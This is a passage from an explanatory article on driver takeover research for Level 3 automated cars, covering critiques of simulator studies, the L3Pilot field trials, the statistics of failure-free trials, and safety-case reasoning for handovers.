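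Finally, critics complain that the experiments repeat what was already known. Researchers were measuring drivers' braking reactions in the 1920s, and by the 1930s they knew that more complicated tasks slow people down. Of the 119 publications that Zhang and colleagues analysed, only five cite a widely used 2000 review of braking times.

The argument about obstacles is convincing, because approved Level 3 cars must now stop for a blocked lane by themselves. The critics accept experiments on what would happen if the car failed to stop, provided the researchers state that purpose. For roadworks or a motorway exit, which a map can show in advance, they recommend testing warning times of 20 seconds or more.

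The critics' evidence about warnings is weaker. They write that in practice cars provide no takeover requests, but by their own figures the system ended automated driving in a quarter of the cases, about 40,000 times. Safety drivers are also instructed to step in early, so many of their interventions may have come before a request was needed. Since 2022, customers in Germany have used cars that issue requests as a normal part of driving. Still, the critics are right that a failure without warning is harder to handle, as the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle showed.

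Old research had supplied only some of the answers, despite the claim that it had supplied them all. Researchers could predict from braking studies that a distracted driver would be slower, but they could hardly have predicted that a takeover request would draw drivers' eyes down to the display, or that people would watch an obstacle approach while waiting for the car to avoid it. Those findings came from tests in real cars, and the critics want more of these tests.

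Defenders of takeover studies reply that they measure much more than speed, including where people look and how they respond to different displays. Critics answer that most of these studies vary the details of the same unrealistic scene. That is true of many experiments, but not of every simulator study. Lu and colleagues had the car fail to issue a takeover request after drivers had learned to expect one, and Large and colleagues tested the same people on five consecutive days. Both used a simulator to learn something that would have been dangerous or expensive to test on a road.

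The effect of fatigue on takeovers is harder to determine. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that people in experiments lasting 1.5 to 3 hours grew tired but could still take over quickly. They note that participants also get faster as they learn what to expect, which may hide the effect of fatigue.

They also ask why companies should sell such cars to the public if an ethics board would not allow an experiment with real hazards. This objection is strong against a car that relies on its driver to avoid a wreck within 7 seconds, but much weaker against one that brakes by itself and asks the driver to take over only to resume an ordinary journey.

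### L3Pilot: real cars, trained drivers

The critics recommend working more closely with carmakers and testing the systems they develop. The largest European attempt to do this was L3Pilot, which Volkswagen led from September 2017 to October 2021. It had 34 partners and a budget of €68 million, of which the European Union paid €36 million. Audi and Volvo Cars both took part, according to a list published by Chalmers. The road tests were under way when Audi gave up its plan for the A8.

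Chalmers' *L3Pilot* describes an original plan to test 100 vehicles with 1,000 drivers in 11 countries. The project ran its road tests partly during the pandemic and ended up with 70 cars in seven countries. The cars covered 400,000 kilometres on motorways, half of it automated and half driven manually for comparison, and another 24,000 automated kilometres in cities. About 750 people experienced the automated driving, but Andreone (2021) indicates that not all of them did so as drivers.

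The tests used real systems in real traffic, but they differed from ordinary use in ways that matter for the handover. *Applying the FESTA methodology to automated driving pilots* (Innamaa, Louw and colleagues, 2020) explains why. In a normal field trial, people use a finished product on their daily journeys for weeks, usually with no researcher in the car. L3Pilot's cars were prototypes, so for safety, legal and ethical reasons they needed specially trained safety drivers and fixed routes.

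Merat, Lee and colleagues (2021) report that on motorways the safety drivers watched for hazards, told the participant to take over in critical situations and sometimes took control themselves. In cities the safety driver sat in the driver's seat. The project cannot show whether an ordinary person, alone in the car, would respond in time to a critical request, because a trained safety driver was there to give the warning or act on it.

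Some of the other participants were professional drivers or employees of the carmakers. Innamaa and colleagues warn that a safety driver's job is to keep the drive safe, not to experience the system as a customer would. Employees may also drive more than most people and differ from them in education. Engineers could change the prototypes during the project, so two participants might not have driven the same version of the car.

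L3Pilot's organisers recognised these gaps and commissioned eight supplementary studies with about 600 people, many of them in simulators or other controlled settings. The project also included the drives on the Gothenburg ring road. Some of L3Pilot's best evidence on handovers therefore came from cars driven by a hidden person. The prototypes mainly provided evidence about how the automation drove and what people thought of it.

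CORDIS's *Piloting Automated Driving on European Roads*, the official European Union summary, reports that automated driving could reduce injuries and deaths on motorways and in cities. The project forecast this by describing the finished systems that developers expected to sell and estimating their effects. Innamaa and colleagues explain that scaling up data from immature prototypes would have been inaccurate.

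According to CORDIS, the results are still somewhat inconclusive, and the benefits will be small if the systems work only in good weather and simple traffic. A successor project, Hi-Drive, ran from 2021 to 2025 and aimed to keep automation running longer with fewer interruptions. Chalmers' *Addressing challenges toward the deployment of higher automation (Hi-Drive)* lists Audi and Volvo Cars among its 41 partners. If the project's aim were achieved, handovers would be rarer, which is good for passengers, but drivers would get less practice and researchers would have fewer takeovers to study.

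### What 48 clean runs can prove

None of the 48 drivers in Volvo's test with 9 or 18 seconds' notice hit the balloon car. That sounds like strong evidence of safety, but the group is small. If each driver has the same chance p of crashing, the chance that n drivers all avoid a crash is:

chance of no crashes = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 6 per cent and 48 drivers, this comes to about 5 per cent. In other words, if 6 per cent of all drivers would crash in this test, researchers would still see a perfect record about one time in 20. By the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence, the experiment can rule out failure rates above roughly 6 per cent and no lower. A simple approximation gives nearly the same answer:

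highest failure rate still plausible = 3 ÷ number of trials without a failure

Fifteen of the 48 were using adaptive cruise control and made no takeover. For the 33 who took over, the limit is about 9 per cent.

| Trials without a single failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 33 | 9 in 100 |
| 48 | 6 in 100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 handovers, researchers would need 30,000 trials without a failure. At half an hour each, a hidden driver would spend 15,000 hours at the wheel, or about nine years of full-time work. If one participant failed, the researchers would need about 47,000 trials to rule out the same rate.

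Existing research falls well short of this. The 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed had 4,556 participants. If each had taken over once and succeeded, that would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,500. L3Pilot's cars drove 200,000 automated kilometres on motorways. At one handover every 10 kilometres, a rate assumed here for illustration, that would be 20,000 handovers, many of them to the same trained people.

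The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the handovers that matter. If healthy, sober employees completed 30,000 successful handovers on a dry track, researchers would learn almost nothing about a driver who is drunk, ill or deeply asleep. Researchers also cannot reach the total by testing 300 people 100 times each, because someone who has practised 99 takeovers is no longer a typical customer.

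### What a safety case needs besides trials

A company can reduce the number of trials it needs by not relying on the driver alone. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a handover, it can treat the driver and the car's own emergency stop as separate layers. When a driver does not respond:

chance that both fail = chance that the driver fails × chance that the car's stop then fails

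If a driver fails to respond to one request in 100, and the car fails to stop safely in one in 1,000 of those cases, both would fail in one handover in 100,000. Testing that rate directly would take 300,000 trials with drivers. Testing the driver's response and the automatic stop separately would take 300 trials with drivers and 3,000 automatic stops, which need no participants. Confidence in the combined rate would be slightly below 95 per cent, because either estimate could be wrong.

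This shortcut works only if the second figure describes stops in the conditions where drivers fail to respond. A blocked camera might cause the takeover request and make the stop more dangerous, so the company would have to test stops with sensors already damaged, in fog and in fast traffic. A safe stop also doesn't help a driver who takes control promptly and steers into an occupied lane. The safety case needs separate evidence for that, including tests with other cars nearby, which Volvo's track did not have.

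The company must also show that the car issues a request whenever it needs to, which trials that begin with an alarm cannot test. Engineers would have to search recorded traffic, simulations and test drives for situations that the car misreads, such as when roadworkers have painted over a lane marking. If the car cannot recognise that it has reached its limit, the company must restrict where the system operates or make the car safe without a request.

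People also make mistakes with systems that work as designed. In *HaTric*, the Swedish researchers Rydström, Karlsson and colleagues (2018) warned of mode confusion, too much or too little trust, fading skills and the effects of boredom. A safety case should explain how the design deals with each of these and include tests with older people, tired people and people who have never read the manual. The Swedish researchers also found few long-term studies of real owners and no studies of the moment when a driver hands control to the car and may wrongly believe that the automation is on.

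Much of this evidence can come only after the car goes on sale. If 100,000 cars each made one handover a day, they would reach 30,000 handovers in less than eight hours. Their recorders could log every request, how long the driver took and whether the car had to stop, and the company could widen the system's limits as the data accumulated. But the recorders would have to send that information to the company, and Ford's cars do not even report an airbag going off.

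A company also cannot use its first customers to find out whether the handover is safe enough to sell. When the car goes on sale, the evidence for its safety has to come mainly from how well it copes when nobody takes over, because the company can test that thoroughly beforehand.
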